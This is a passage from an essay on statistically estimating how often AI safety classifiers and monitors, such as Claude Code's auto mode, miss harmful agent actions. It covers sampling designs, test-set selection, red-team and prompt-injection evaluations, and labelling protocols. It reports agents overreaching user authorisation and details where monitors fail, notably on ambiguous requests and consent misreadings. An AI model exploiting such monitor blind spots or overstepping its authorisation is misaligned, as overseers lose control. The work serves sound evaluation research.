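where *N*ₕ is the size of the group and *p*ₕ is its harmful share. For 2,000 reviews, this puts 786 in the high-scoring group and 1,214 in the low-scoring one. A simple random sample would put only about 190 in the high-scoring group. The standard error of the estimated misses falls from 70 to 48, and the evaluator would need about 4,100 simple random reviews to match that.

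The low-scoring group still gets most of the reviews, even though its decisions are almost 40 times less likely to be harmful. That group is very large, and each miss found in it represents many others. The rule also uses a square root, so a high-scoring decision is only about six times as likely to enter the sample as a low-scoring one.

Importance sampling extends the same idea from groups to single decisions, giving each decision its own chance of selection and therefore its own weight. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) uses a formula for the best chances. For estimating recall, the catch rate *R*, an allowed decision should have a chance proportional to *R* × √(probability that it is harmful), and a stopped one a chance proportional to (1 − *R*) × √(that probability). If *R* is 80%, an allowed decision should be four times as likely to be selected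 as a stopped one with the same probability of being harmful.

The evaluator knows neither *R* nor the probabilities in advance, so Marchant and Rubinstein start from the system's scores and revise the chances as labels come in. They tested this method on software that decides whether two database records describe the same person or product, where non-matches can outnumber matches by more than 3,000 to one. It needed up to 83% fewer labels than competing methods for equally accurate estimates. A later version, in *Needle in a Haystack*, was best or tied for best on six of seven data sets. On one of them, simple random sampling had at least ten times its mean squared error. These results are for the F1 score, which combines precision with recall. The advantage largely disappeared on data where matches were common.

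Tang and colleagues found much smaller gains with medical records. In their adaptive design, reviewers first read a random pilot sample. The evaluators then divide unflagged patients into five groups by predicted risk, estimate each group's miss rate from the pilot, and switch to Neyman's rule only if they expect a worthwhile gain. In simulations, this design reduced error by about 4% when risk scores were strongly related to misses. It did not consistently help with the breast cancer records.

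The difference probably has two causes. First, the breast cancer scores did not separate the misses well. A simple random sample would have had only 1.08 to 1.24 times the variance of the ideal allocation, which requires knowing every group's miss rate exactly. Second, the pilot was too small to show where the misses were. At the three-year endpoint, 75 charts contain a little over one miss on average.

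### When the misses have the lowest scores

All of this assumes that harmful commands tend to get higher scores than harmless ones. But a classifier gives low scores to harmful commands that it completely fails to detect. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), which also uses importance sampling for rare categories, warns that many neural networks' scores do not match the true probabilities, particularly for such categories.

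Suppose the evaluator is wrong about which group contains more misses, with 20 of the 100 in the high-scoring group and 80 in the low-scoring group. The next table compares three ways of dividing 2,000 reviews between the groups. The last two columns give the standard error of the estimated number of misses.

| Reviews in high-scoring / low-scoring group | 80 misses score high, 20 low | 20 misses score high, 80 low |
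|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample (about 190 / 1,810) | 70 | 70 |
| Neyman's rule for the first pattern (786 / 1,214) | 48 | 78 |
| Heavy tilt (1,800 / 200) | 97 | 190 |

Neyman's rule does slightly worse than a simple random sample if the scores are misleading. The heavy tilt does worse than a simple random sample even if they aren't, and much worse under the second pattern. In 84% of heavy-tilt audits under that pattern, reviewers find no miss in the low-scoring group, so they estimate about 20 misses in total and a catch rate of 95%. In most of the remaining audits they find one, which counts as 450, and the estimated catch rate drops to about 46%. The estimated number of misses is still correct on average, but no single audit's estimate comes close to the true catch rate of 80%. Reviewers can't detect this problem from the usual standard error, because a group with no misses in the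 sample contributes zero to it.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) describes real misses of this kind. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. It missed 55% of the remote jobs, but its false-positive rate was below 1%, so checking only the postings it flagged would have been reassuring. The model tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and to miss long ones that mentioned it once.

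Farahat's audit samples both flagged and unflagged postings in every group, and samples the unflagged ones most heavily where missed remote jobs are most likely. The largest unflagged group still contributes most of the uncertainty, because each posting read there can represent 300. The pattern also suggests that grouping postings by length would be useful. For an agent, the groups might be based on command type or session length, which the log records regardless of how the classifier labels the command.

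Reserving some of the reviews for a simple random sample limits the error that poor suspicion scores can cause. Marchant and Rubinstein (2017) draw a fixed share of cases uniformly and the rest according to suspicion. If half of the 2,000 reviews come from a uniform draw, no reviewed decision can represent more than about 100 decisions, twice the usual 50. This gives up some precision when the scores are good, but it seems sensible for an evaluator who has no independent evidence about where the misses are.

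An evaluator must give every kind of allowed decision some chance of review. If the evaluator in the second pattern skipped the 90,000 low-scoring commands as obviously safe, the audit would find only the 20 misses in the other group, and a bigger budget would make the false figure of 95% more precise without correcting it.

### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have long audited discarded documents in a similar way. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the null set (the documents that a search did not return or reviewers classed as irrelevant) and count the relevant ones.

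The City of Rockford and the drug company Mallinckrodt disputed one such test in the city's lawsuit over the price of the company's drug Acthar. Both sides had agreed to search Mallinckrodt's files by keyword, but the plaintiffs also wanted the company to sample the null set, hand over any relevant documents it found, and discuss whether to change the search terms. Mallinckrodt objected to the cost. In its *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found the sample reasonable and proportionate, and noted that the company had offered no evidence of the burden.

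The plaintiffs proposed a sample size based on 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, the same settings led to an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399 in legal search. That number comes from a standard formula for the worst case, in which half of the documents are relevant. The formula gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02², or about 2,401, and the finite-population correction lowers this slightly.

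This margin applies to elusion, not recall. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* criticizes quoting sample sizes this way because it strongly implies that recall is equally precise. By the same convention, the 2,000 reviews in the running example have a margin of 2.2 points, but the exact interval for the catch rate is 44 points wide.

Low elusion does not guarantee high recall either. The Illinois court quotes a 2012 commentary that called a result reasonable if less than 5% of a null-set sample was potentially relevant. If 5% of the 99,500 allowed decisions in the example were harmful, the intervention would have missed 4,975 harmful decisions and caught 7% of the total.

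*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, explains why many practitioners prefer elusion tests when relevant documents are rare. The resulting proportion is easier to interpret, and reviewers may have fewer irrelevant documents to read. But the test is easier partly because it omits the comparison with what the search found, which a catch rate requires.

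ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the null set can also overstate recall. People often review the documents that the software selects, and they may reject relevant ones. The same problem arises when an agent's permission check escalates commands to a person. Suppose the check flags 400 of 500 harmful commands and the person approves 100 of those 400. The whole system then stops 300, or 60%, but a sample of the commands that the check itself allowed would still suggest 80%.

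ACEDS therefore recommends also sampling reviewed documents, including those coded relevant and those coded irrelevant. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken* describes a court-ordered protocol that does this. It combines 500 documents that a human reviewer coded as relevant, 500 coded as irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody had reviewed. An expert in the case labels all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. Because the groups differ in size, calculating recall requires weighting the expert's counts.

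Keeping the expert blind stops earlier verdicts from influencing the new labels. Farahat reports suggestive but not conclusive evidence of a similar influence in the job postings. When a person could see the salary while deciding whether a job was remote, the verdicts varied with pay about three times as steeply as in a blind reading. Reviewers of an agent's log could likewise judge each command without seeing whether the classifier had blocked it.

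## How the choice of test cases changes the rate

Random audits require many reviews when harm is rare, so developers usually measure the catch rate on a test set of decisions they already know to be harmful. They then know how many harmful decisions there are to catch, but the rate depends on how the cases were collected. In tests of Claude Code's auto mode published in 2026, the miss rate ranged from 5.7% to 81%.

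### Auto mode on different test sets

Anthropic's first post on auto mode gives results for two test sets. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent pursued the user's goal but went beyond what the user had authorised. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic examples of data leaks, such as commands that send sensitive data to an outside server.

Anthropic's August 2026 post reports that auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions, running existing benchmarks for monitors, and running dynamic tests. Anthropic's post also reports that auto mode's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after changes to the classifier.

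In April 2026, Ji and colleagues found by far the highest miss rate. They wrote 128 requests with a clear general aim but unclear limits, such as cancelling "stale" jobs on a cluster where some of the jobs belonged to other people. For each request, a fixed rule determined which targets the agent could touch. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that broke the rule: 51 never reached the classifier, and the classifier missed 64 of the other 91.

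| Test cases | Harmful actions | Missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 142 | 81.0% | 74% to 87% |
| Ambiguous requests, actions the classifier evaluated | 91 | 70.3% | 60% to 79% |
| Planted dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% | 9% to 13% |
| Apollo's attacks, before changes | not given | 12% | |
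| Apollo's attacks, after changes | not given | 7% | |

Ji and colleagues report the interval for all actions on ambiguous requests. The others are simple binomial intervals, which treat every case as independent.

The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions. Nine misses would give 17.3%, with an interval from about 9% to 30%. The classifier first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then a slower one that re-examines whatever the first flagged. Anthropic reports that the first check alone missed 6.6% of the actions, which doesn't match a whole number of misses, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. The published percentages may therefore be averages over several runs, so the number of misses behind the 17% is also uncertain.

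Changes to auto mode may explain some of the differences. By August, Anthropic had added a category of data leaks that the classifier should never approve, rules about where secrets and confidential data may go, and a check of the repository's state before commands that could discard unsaved work. The 5.7% for leaks was therefore measured on an older classifier. The drop from 17% on real actions to 11% on planted commands could reflect a better classifier, different cases or chance.

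Version changes cannot explain all of the variation, however. The 17% and the 5.7% come from the same classifier, and Ji and colleagues tested the same two-stage design within months of the first post. *Shall We Approve?*, which tested auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier model, also reports a large gap between sets of tasks. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks in SABER, a benchmark of 682 tasks in which an agent can cause harm while carrying out a development request. Of the 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroys a file, 62.7% ended in harm.

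Those two percentages are not miss rates, because many tasks end safely without any block. With no approval check, 19.7% and 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm. Auto mode therefore appears to have prevented about a quarter of the harmful outcomes on SABER and an eighth on the other benchmark. This comparison is rough because the unguarded agent ran in different software.

### Cases that somebody noticed

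Because the 52 real actions came from employee denials and later flags, obviously harmful actions are probably overrepresented among them. Suppose an agent takes 100 obviously harmful actions and 100 subtly harmful ones, and the classifier catches 95% of the obvious ones and 50% of the subtle ones. Its true catch rate is 72.5%. If employees notice half of the obvious actions but only 5% of the subtle ones, the test set will contain 50 obvious cases and five subtle ones, and the classifier will catch about 91% of them.

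The choice of test cases can also make the estimated catch rate too low. Once a classifier is in use, users mostly encounter harm that it missed. A test set built from their complaints will consist largely of these past misses, so the same classifier will do badly on it even if it catches most harm.

### Planted cases can be easier or harder than real ones

Planting cases avoids this selection, but the evaluator then decides how hard they are. Many of the 1,000 synthetic leaks disguise what they do, yet auto mode missed a much smaller share of them than of the real actions. Mistakes about consent probably explain much of the difference. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, it may wrongly treat a request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite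 a branch's history. Few ordinary requests look like permission to send credentials to an unknown server, so the synthetic leaks seldom raise this problem.

Anthropic warns against taking the 7% miss rate on Apollo's attacks as the miss rate on real traffic, which could be higher or lower. The attacks look harder to catch, because Anthropic describes them as built to find where the classifier fails and as more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted. But a malicious action may be easier to recognise than a well-meant one that goes slightly too far. Even before the changes, auto mode missed 12% of Apollo's attacks, compared with 17% of the real overreaching actions, although with only 52 real cases this difference could be due to chance.

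Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measures how much the difficulty of planted cases matters. In this benchmark, an assistant serving several customers states a personal detail, such as a delivery address. A monitor reads the exchange and must decide whether the detail belongs to the customer who asked or leaked from someone else's data. The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of harmless exchanges that the monitor lets through. Guessing gives 50%. For any monitor that reads a single exchange,

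balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the harmful exchanges differ from the harmless ones. It is 0 if both kinds have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap.

Xu controls TV by choosing what leaks. If the leaked address looks like any other address, TV is 0 and no monitor can do better than 50%. If the assistant gives a blood group when the customer asked for an address, TV is 1, and a 20-line program gets a perfect score by checking whether the value is valid for the field. Nine language models scored about 50% on the hidden leaks and averaged 60.9% on the obvious ones. When Xu told seven of the models to check whether the value was of the right kind, their average on the obvious leaks rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same monitor could therefore score at chance or well above it, depending on the proportion of obvious leaks in the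 benchmark.

### Leaving out borderline cases

Test sets often contain only clear cases, partly because people agree on how to label them. For example, the planted commands in Anthropic's study were all clearly dangerous. Leaving out unclear cases usually raises the catch rate.

Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a monitor the company sells, which scores each action of a coding agent from 1 (benign) to 10 (catastrophic) and by default blocks those that score 6 or more. Apollo made 900 test sessions by inserting failures of a chosen severity into real sessions, then tested the monitor on 1,965 tool calls from them. Apollo reports that the monitor caught 92.9% of calls with a true severity of 8 to 10 and blocked none with a severity of 1 to 3.

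These headline figures leave out severities 4 to 7, although the default setting is meant to block 6s and 7s. On Apollo's scale, a 7 is an action, such as force-pushing over a project's main branch, that a careful user would want stopped even in low-stakes work. The monitor flagged every call rated 9 or 10, so all the high-severity misses were 8s. If a third of the high-severity calls were 8s, the monitor caught about 79% of the 8s. The catch rate is probably lower still for 7s and 6s, which are closer to the threshold. If calls were spread evenly across severities 6 to 10, and the monitor caught 40% of 6s and 60% of 7s (both invented figures), it would catch about 76% overall.

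Ji and colleagues instead concentrated on borderline cases by placing permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The classifier then missed harmful actions and blocked harmless ones much more often. It blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions that it evaluated, compared with 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. Leniency alone would not explain both increases, because a more lenient classifier would have blocked fewer harmless actions. Ji and colleagues say that their miss rate is not comparable with the 17% and attribute the difference to the workload.

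### Near-duplicates

A test set can be large and still contain little independent evidence. Anthropic does not say how many of the 1,053 planted commands were distinct. Suppose there were only 20, each shown to about 50 testers, and auto mode always made the same decision on the same command. If it missed two of the 20, the miss rate would be 10%, with an interval from about 1% to 32%. Treating all 1,053 as independent would give an interval about four percentage points wide.

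The same post reports an evaluation of prompt injection, in which text is placed in a website or file to hijack the agent. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But if the ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, there are effectively 72 cases and the limit is about 4%. The evaluation is also a weak test of auto mode's catch rate, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded when the models ran without it.

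Evaluators can allow for near-duplicates by resampling whole families of cases. They draw families at random, with replacement, until they have as many families as the original test set, then calculate the miss rate. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) does this for 416 errors planted in records of AI agents working with a simulated hospital database. The errors come from only 162 tasks, so each resample keeps all the records from one task together.

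The width of the interval depends on which cases are grouped as a family when resampling. Ji and colleagues resampled whole requests and got an interval from 73.8% to 87.4%, hardly wider than the simple binomial one. But the 128 requests are variations on four tasks, and auto mode's miss rate varied widely between those tasks.

| Task | Harmful actions | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 32 | 17 | 53% |
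| Restarting services | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Deleting old branches | 22 | 17 | 77% |
| Deleting stored files | 84 | 78 | 93% |

Resampling the four tasks instead gives an interval from roughly 56% to 92%, though this is also unreliable with so few tasks. The narrower interval is adequate for a claim about these four tasks, but a claim about ambiguous requests in general needs more kinds of task. Adding more wordings of the same four would not help much.

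### Tuning on the test set

A catch rate is usually too high if it is measured on the same cases developers used to improve the intervention. Anthropic used its set of 52 real overreaching actions to tune the classifier's first stage and to decide which parts of the session the classifier should read. In a set that small, a single verdict changes the miss rate by almost two percentage points, so the best of several versions may have scored best by luck. If five versions each really miss 20% of such actions and their errors are independent, the best one will miss about 14% of the test cases on average. In practice, similar versions tend to miss the same cases, which makes the effect smaller.

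Apollo Research likewise chose Watcher Live's models and thresholds to get the best results on its own evaluations. It reports no separate figure for cases kept out of this process.

For auto mode, Apollo shared one set of attacks with Anthropic and held back a second. After Anthropic changed the classifier, Apollo retested auto mode on the held-back set. According to Anthropic, auto mode now caught about half of the held-back attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the original miss rate on these attacks was 12%, the new rate is 6% + 2% × 88%, or about 7.8%. The published 7% combines both sets, so it includes the attacks that Anthropic had seen.

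### Accidental clues

Planted cases can also contain unintended clues. In the first version of Xu's benchmark, each of 40 test topics had a handwritten pair of values, one belonging to the customer and one to somebody else. Xu wanted pairs where nobody could tell from a single exchange which value was the customer's. Two advanced language models checked all 40 pairs and found no problem. But in 25 of the 28 pairs that had a natural order, the other person's value was larger or later. If the order were random, a pattern at least this lopsided would occur about three times in 100,000.

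A monitor could exploit this pattern without understanding the leak. Xu fixed it by giving each topic a pool of four interchangeable values, drawing two at random and flipping a coin to decide which belonged to the customer. The fix overturned three earlier findings. Models that could see the customer's true stored value had appeared to reach 90%, but they scored 68.2% on the repaired benchmark because they had partly relied on which value was larger instead of checking whether the two matched. Another model, which had seemed unable to exceed 50% whatever help it received, reached 79%. The third finding, that reasoning made monitors worse, was reversed.

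The first change shows that a clue can inflate a score, and the second shows that a flawed construction can also hide ability. A simple count across all the pairs revealed this pattern, which reviewers can easily miss when they read one case at a time because each pair looks plausible on its own.

Inserting a harmful step into a real record creates a similar risk, because the new step may differ in style from the agent's own steps and a monitor may react to that difference. Ghafouri tested for this with 60 harmless edits, such as reordering the fields of a request or adding a trailing zero to a number. The edits had little effect on the verdicts of the language models judging the records, so the models were probably responding to the errors themselves.

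Ghafouri also compares each faulty record with its correct original, which guards against rewarding a judge that flags almost everything. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct records and flagged the faulty ones no more often. Their catch rate alone would have suggested that they detected about half of the errors.

### Reweighting by type of harm

An evaluator who knows the catch rate for each type of harm can calculate what the overall rate would be for a different mix:

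*R* = *s*₁*R*₁ + *s*₂*R*₂ + … + *s*ₖ*R*ₖ

Here *s*ᵢ is the share of all harmful decisions that belong to type *i*, and *R*ᵢ is the catch rate for that type. The shares add up to one. The formula assumes that, within each type, the test cases are as hard to catch as the real cases.

Ghafouri's results show how much the mix of test cases can affect the rate. Ghafouri compares three ways of detecting the planted errors: the benchmark's original grader, a stricter program that checks the agent's steps against rules, and a majority vote of six language models.

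| Planted error | Cases | Grader | Rule checker | Model majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
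| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong medical code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader has the highest overall rate, yet it passed all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. It caught every other error, so its catch rate is one minus the share of errors that are skipped checks. That share is 9% in the test set only because Ghafouri planted 38 such errors. If half of all errors were skipped checks and the others kept their current proportions, the grader would rank last, catching 50% of errors, compared with 84% for the rule checker and 90% for the models.

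Skipped checks may well be more common in practice. Of 587 unmodified agent runs that the grader passed, the rule checker flagged nine. In all nine, the agent correctly placed no order but had never retrieved the laboratory result that would justify that decision. These runs do not establish the true mix of errors, however, because the rule checker misses some errors, such as wrong medical codes. Ghafouri leaves a study of naturally occurring errors to future work.

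The same calculation for auto mode has to use an invented mix of harms. The next table combines the catch rates for the synthetic leaks (94.3%), the real overreaching actions (83%) and Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests (19%).

| Data leaks | Overreaching actions | Ambiguous requests | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 5% | 87% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 78% |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 59% |

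None of these totals is an estimate of auto mode's real catch rate. The three tests defined harm differently, and the 83% figure is very imprecise. The categories also overlap, because an agent that misreads an ambiguous request may overreach as a result.

Evaluators usually don't know the true shares for the same reason they don't know the catch rate. Both depend on all harmful decisions, including the misses, but evaluators mostly see the ones that somebody caught. In the last row of the table, ambiguous requests account for 40% of the harmful decisions but only 13% of the catches. An evaluator who weighted each type of request by its share of the catches would calculate a catch rate of 77% instead of 59%.

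Dividing the catches of each type by that type's catch rate corrects this in principle. If auto mode made 400 catches with the mix in the last row, 52 of them would come from ambiguous requests, and 52 / 0.19 gives about 270 harmful actions of that type. But the result is very sensitive to the catch rate when that rate is low. Ji and colleagues' interval for the catch rate runs from 12.6% to 26.2%, which would put the number anywhere from about 200 to 410. The method fails completely for a type that the intervention never catches. For example, the grader's log would contain no skipped laboratory checks, however many the agents had skipped.

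A random audit of allowed decisions can fill this gap because it finds misses of every type in proportion to how often they occur. But an audit that finds only two misses, as in the running example, gives very little information about the mix of types. The shares also change over time as developers release new agents and users give them different work, so weights from last year's audit may no longer apply.

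## How labelling rules decide what counts as a miss

A random audit can find misses of every type, but reviewers still have to judge which decisions were harmful. Their verdicts depend on the labelling protocol, which includes the written rule, the evidence they see and how they settle doubtful cases. Changing the protocol can change the catch rate a great deal, even if the intervention stays the same.

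### The written rule and its cut-off

Suppose every harmful decision in the running example is a deletion the user did not request. Two other evaluators label the same log under different rules. One also counts requested deletions as harmful, which adds 60 of the 100 false alarms and 340 allowed commands to the total. The other counts only unrequested deletions that cause severe losses.

| Rule | Caught | Missed | Catch rate | Precision |
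|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every irreversible deletion | 460 | 440 | 51% | 92% |
| Unrequested deletions | 400 | 100 | 80% | 80% |
| Unrequested deletions with severe losses | 190 | 10 | 95% | 38% |

A narrower rule for what counts as harmful usually raises the catch rate, as removing borderline cases from a test set does, because the remaining harmful decisions are easier to catch. But precision falls, since some blocked decisions that used to count as catches now count as false alarms. An evaluator who reports both figures under the same rule therefore gains little by narrowing it.

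Evaluators of coding agents differ on whether a user's request affects how an action is labelled. With Claude Code's auto mode, the difficult cases mostly depend on what the user authorised. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, instead instructs classifiers to label a destructive operation as destructive even when the user has explicitly permitted it. A separate program then decides whether to allow the operation.

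Severity cut-offs vary just as widely. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) compare their system, in which language models argue over whether a chatbot's reply breaks a written policy, with other automated judges. Two of those judges rate replies from 1 to 10, but one counts a reply as a successful attack only if it scores 10, while the other counts any score above 2. An evaluator who used such ratings as reference labels could greatly change the number of replies counted as harmful by moving the cut-off.

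An intervention can also do badly because it applies a different rule from the labellers. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,000 simulated agent sessions as safe or unsafe, judging each session as a whole. They tested guard models with the models' own standard prompts. Qwen3Guard's prompt covers only the assistant's last response, and its list of harms includes violence and personal data but not careless use of tools. Qwen3Guard caught 0.4% of the unsafe sessions, while GPT-5.4, which was asked about the whole session, caught 87.1%. The different question is only part of the explanation, because Qwen3-4B, a small general model, was asked the same question as GPT-5.4 and caught 6.4%.

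### Agreement with a rulebook

Beno's study shows how much a catch rate can depend on telling the classifier what the labellers counted as a hazard. GPT-6 wrote 2,643 synthetic tool calls, each a single command, file operation or request to an outside service that a coding agent might propose. Each call has labels for 28 rules, such as "permanently deletes data" or "reads credential material". The main results cover 23 of these rules and a held-out set of 1,108 calls with 1,610 hazard labels (each marking that a call meets one rule's description of a hazard).

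A classifier called Jev 1.14 caught 89.3% of the hazards when given a one-sentence definition of each rule, and 98.2% when given examples and counterexamples as well. The calls and labels were the same both times, but misses fell from about 172 to about 29.

The examples added detail to the rule on permanent deletion, whose definition covers deleting files "instead of moving them to a recoverable trash". The longer text includes generated folders such as `node_modules`, which a developer can recreate with one command, but excludes deleting a git branch, which falls under another rule. A classifier given only the definition might reasonably allow the deletion of such a folder, and the evaluation would record a miss. Beno accepts that such a miss "may be a defensible narrower reading".

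With the longer text, Jev would have interrupted 12 of 252 harmless calls instead of 77, so it did not simply become stricter. All 23 classifiers in the comparison gained recall, by between 5.5 and 26.1 percentage points. On 320 calls from scenarios written later, Jev's recall rose from 84.6% to 95.6%, which is good evidence that the gain carries over to new situations. But the labels for these calls came from the same process, so the higher recall is not evidence that the rulebook separates harmful calls from harmless ones correctly.

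An operator who has adopted the full rulebook should use the higher figure, provided the classifier receives the full text. For an operator who writes one-sentence rules, 89.3% measures agreement with Beno's interpretation of those sentences, which may differ from what the operator meant.

The miss rate also depends on whether the classifier has to identify the right hazard. A single call can break several rules. With definitions alone, Jev missed 10.7% of the hazard labels, but it missed every applicable rule on only 3.1% of the 768 hazardous calls. With examples, it missed 1.8% of the labels and every applicable rule on 1.3% of the calls. The per-call figures are more relevant if any alarm leads to the same block, and the per-label figures are more relevant if different rules lead to different responses.

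### Two labellers can share a mistake

After GPT-6 labelled the calls, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled them again without seeing the first labels. The two models agreed on 99.9% of labels and on every label for 96.6% of calls, so they disagreed on at least one label in roughly 90 calls.

Ninety disagreements are a small share of tens of thousands of labels, but most of those labels mark a rule as not applying. The whole data set has only about 3,700 hazard labels for the 23 rules. If all 90 disagreements concerned hazard labels, they would affect about 2.4% of them, which is more than Jev's final miss rate of 1.8%. Models settled the disagreements before the tests began, so the result also depends on how well they settled them.

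Even perfect agreement between two labellers would not show that their labels are right. When there are only two possible labels, they disagree only if exactly one of them is wrong. Suppose each is right 95% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of cases. If they are wrong on the same cases, they agree on 100%. High agreement rules out frequent separate mistakes but not shared ones, and two models that follow the same rulebook may well share some.

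*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) reports a direct check for shared mistakes. Language models had audited the tasks in CyberGym, a software vulnerability benchmark, for inconsistent materials in two rounds. Reviewers then checked a sample of 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which the labels agreed, without seeing the labels or the models' reports, and changed two labels.

Both changes came from a group of 149 tasks, of which the reviewers had read 25. Scaling up to all 149 gives about 12 wrong labels, or 0.85% of the 1,400. The reviewers found no errors in the 65 tasks they read from the remaining 1,251. If we treat the 65 as a simple random sample, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 58 more wrong labels there.

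Shared mistakes inflate the catch rate most when the classifier makes them too. Suppose the labelling model labels 60 of the 100 misses in the running example as harmless for the same reason the classifier did. The evaluator then finds only 40 misses and reports a catch rate of 91% instead of 80%.

One of the classifiers in Beno's study runs on GPT-6 Luna, which shares a name with the model that wrote and labelled the calls. It caught 98.5% of hazards with examples, about the same as six others, so there is no sign that it benefited. But all the labellers and classifiers were AI models, and this comparison would not reveal a blind spot they all shared. Before the tests, people reviewed only the development cases.

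### What the labeller sees

Some calls can't be judged from their text alone. In Beno's example, a push to a remote repository called `origin` may be routine if the repository belongs to the project, but may leak code if it belongs to somebody else. Beno therefore labels each call twice, once from the call alone and once with trusted facts about the project.

Extra context can move the catch rate in either direction. Suppose project facts show that 50 allowed pushes in the running example went to a stranger's repository, which makes them misses, and that 30 of the 400 apparent catches were routine. The catch rate then falls from 80% to 370 / 520, or 71%. If the facts had instead shown that 50 of the apparent misses were harmless, the rate would have risen to 89%.

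Labellers should have as much context as possible when measuring how much harm the whole system lets through. To check whether the classifier uses its information well, a developer should also calculate the rate for only the cases that can be decided from the classifier's input. A large gap between the two rates suggests that the classifier needs more information, rather than a better way of using what it has.

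Showing reviewers the intervention's verdict is different because it can influence their labels. If reviewers who know that the classifier allowed a command overlook a quarter of the misses, the running example appears to have 75 misses, and the estimated catch rate rises to 84%. Knowing that the classifier blocked a command can also raise the estimate, by leading reviewers to count false alarms as catches.

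Blinding has a drawback, since the classifier's reasoning may reveal a harm that the reviewer overlooked. In one example from Suleymanov and colleagues, a chatbot explained how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs, and the original label was "safe". A reviewer who saw why the system flagged it might have noticed the problem sooner. To get the benefits of both blinding and the classifier's reasoning, an evaluator can record a blind verdict first, then show the reviewer the reasoning and record any change. Similarly, when a blind verdict conflicted with the existing label, the CyberGym reviewers went back to the source code and ran it where necessary.

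### Split votes and undecided cases

When labellers disagree, the rule for combining their votes acts like another cut-off for what counts as harmful. If all three labellers must call a decision harmful, only the clearest cases count, which usually raises the catch rate. Requiring just one vote usually lowers it.

Suleymanov and colleagues had three people label replies to nine kinds of prompts, most of them attacks, and used the majority verdict as the label. On average, 87.7% of verdicts were unanimous. For Puzzler, an attack that hides a harmful request behind indirect clues, only 64 of 100 verdicts were unanimous. Dropping the split cases would remove more than a third of the Puzzler replies but none of the replies to two other kinds of prompts.

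A labelling protocol can match expert judgment more often and still miss more label errors. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) compares two protocols in which crowd workers checked the existing labels of film and product reviews. Experts judged 100 of the same reviews without seeing the original labels or the workers' answers. The workers' results matched the experts' on 52% of reviews under the old protocol and 72% under the new one. The new protocol wrongly classed fewer reviews as having no agreed answer (4%, down from 31%), but its workers wrongly accepted the existing label more often (17%, up from 5%). The experts agreed with each other only 79% of the time.

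Labellers may also be unable to classify some decisions. Suppose the random sample in the running example contains four such decisions in addition to the two misses. If the evaluator leaves out those four or counts them as harmless, the catch rate is still about 80%. If the evaluator counts them as harmful, the estimated number of misses rises to about 300 and the catch rate falls to 57%.

Beno leaves unknown labels out of the results. On the held-out set, 373 of 25,484 labels were unknown or excluded for other reasons. This is only 1.5% of all labels, but it equals almost a quarter of the number of hazard labels, so recall could change noticeably if many of the 373 are hazards. If a classifier failed to respond to a known hazard, however, Beno counted a miss.

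### Rechecking only the disagreements

Evaluators often review the apparent misses after a test and find that some of the labels were wrong. They may then correct those labels and recalculate the rate. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis when the second check covers only the cases where the test and the reference disagree. The statistician Alula Hadgu criticised the practice in the 1990s.

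The corrections can only improve the measured performance of the system under test. A recheck removes a miss if the decision turns out to be harmless, and adds a catch if a supposed false alarm turns out to be harmful. Nobody rechecks the decisions that were labelled harmless and that the system also passed as harmless, where any harmful ones would add misses.

Suppose half of 1,000 decisions are harmful, and 10% of the labels in each half are wrong at random. The next table assumes that every recheck is correct.

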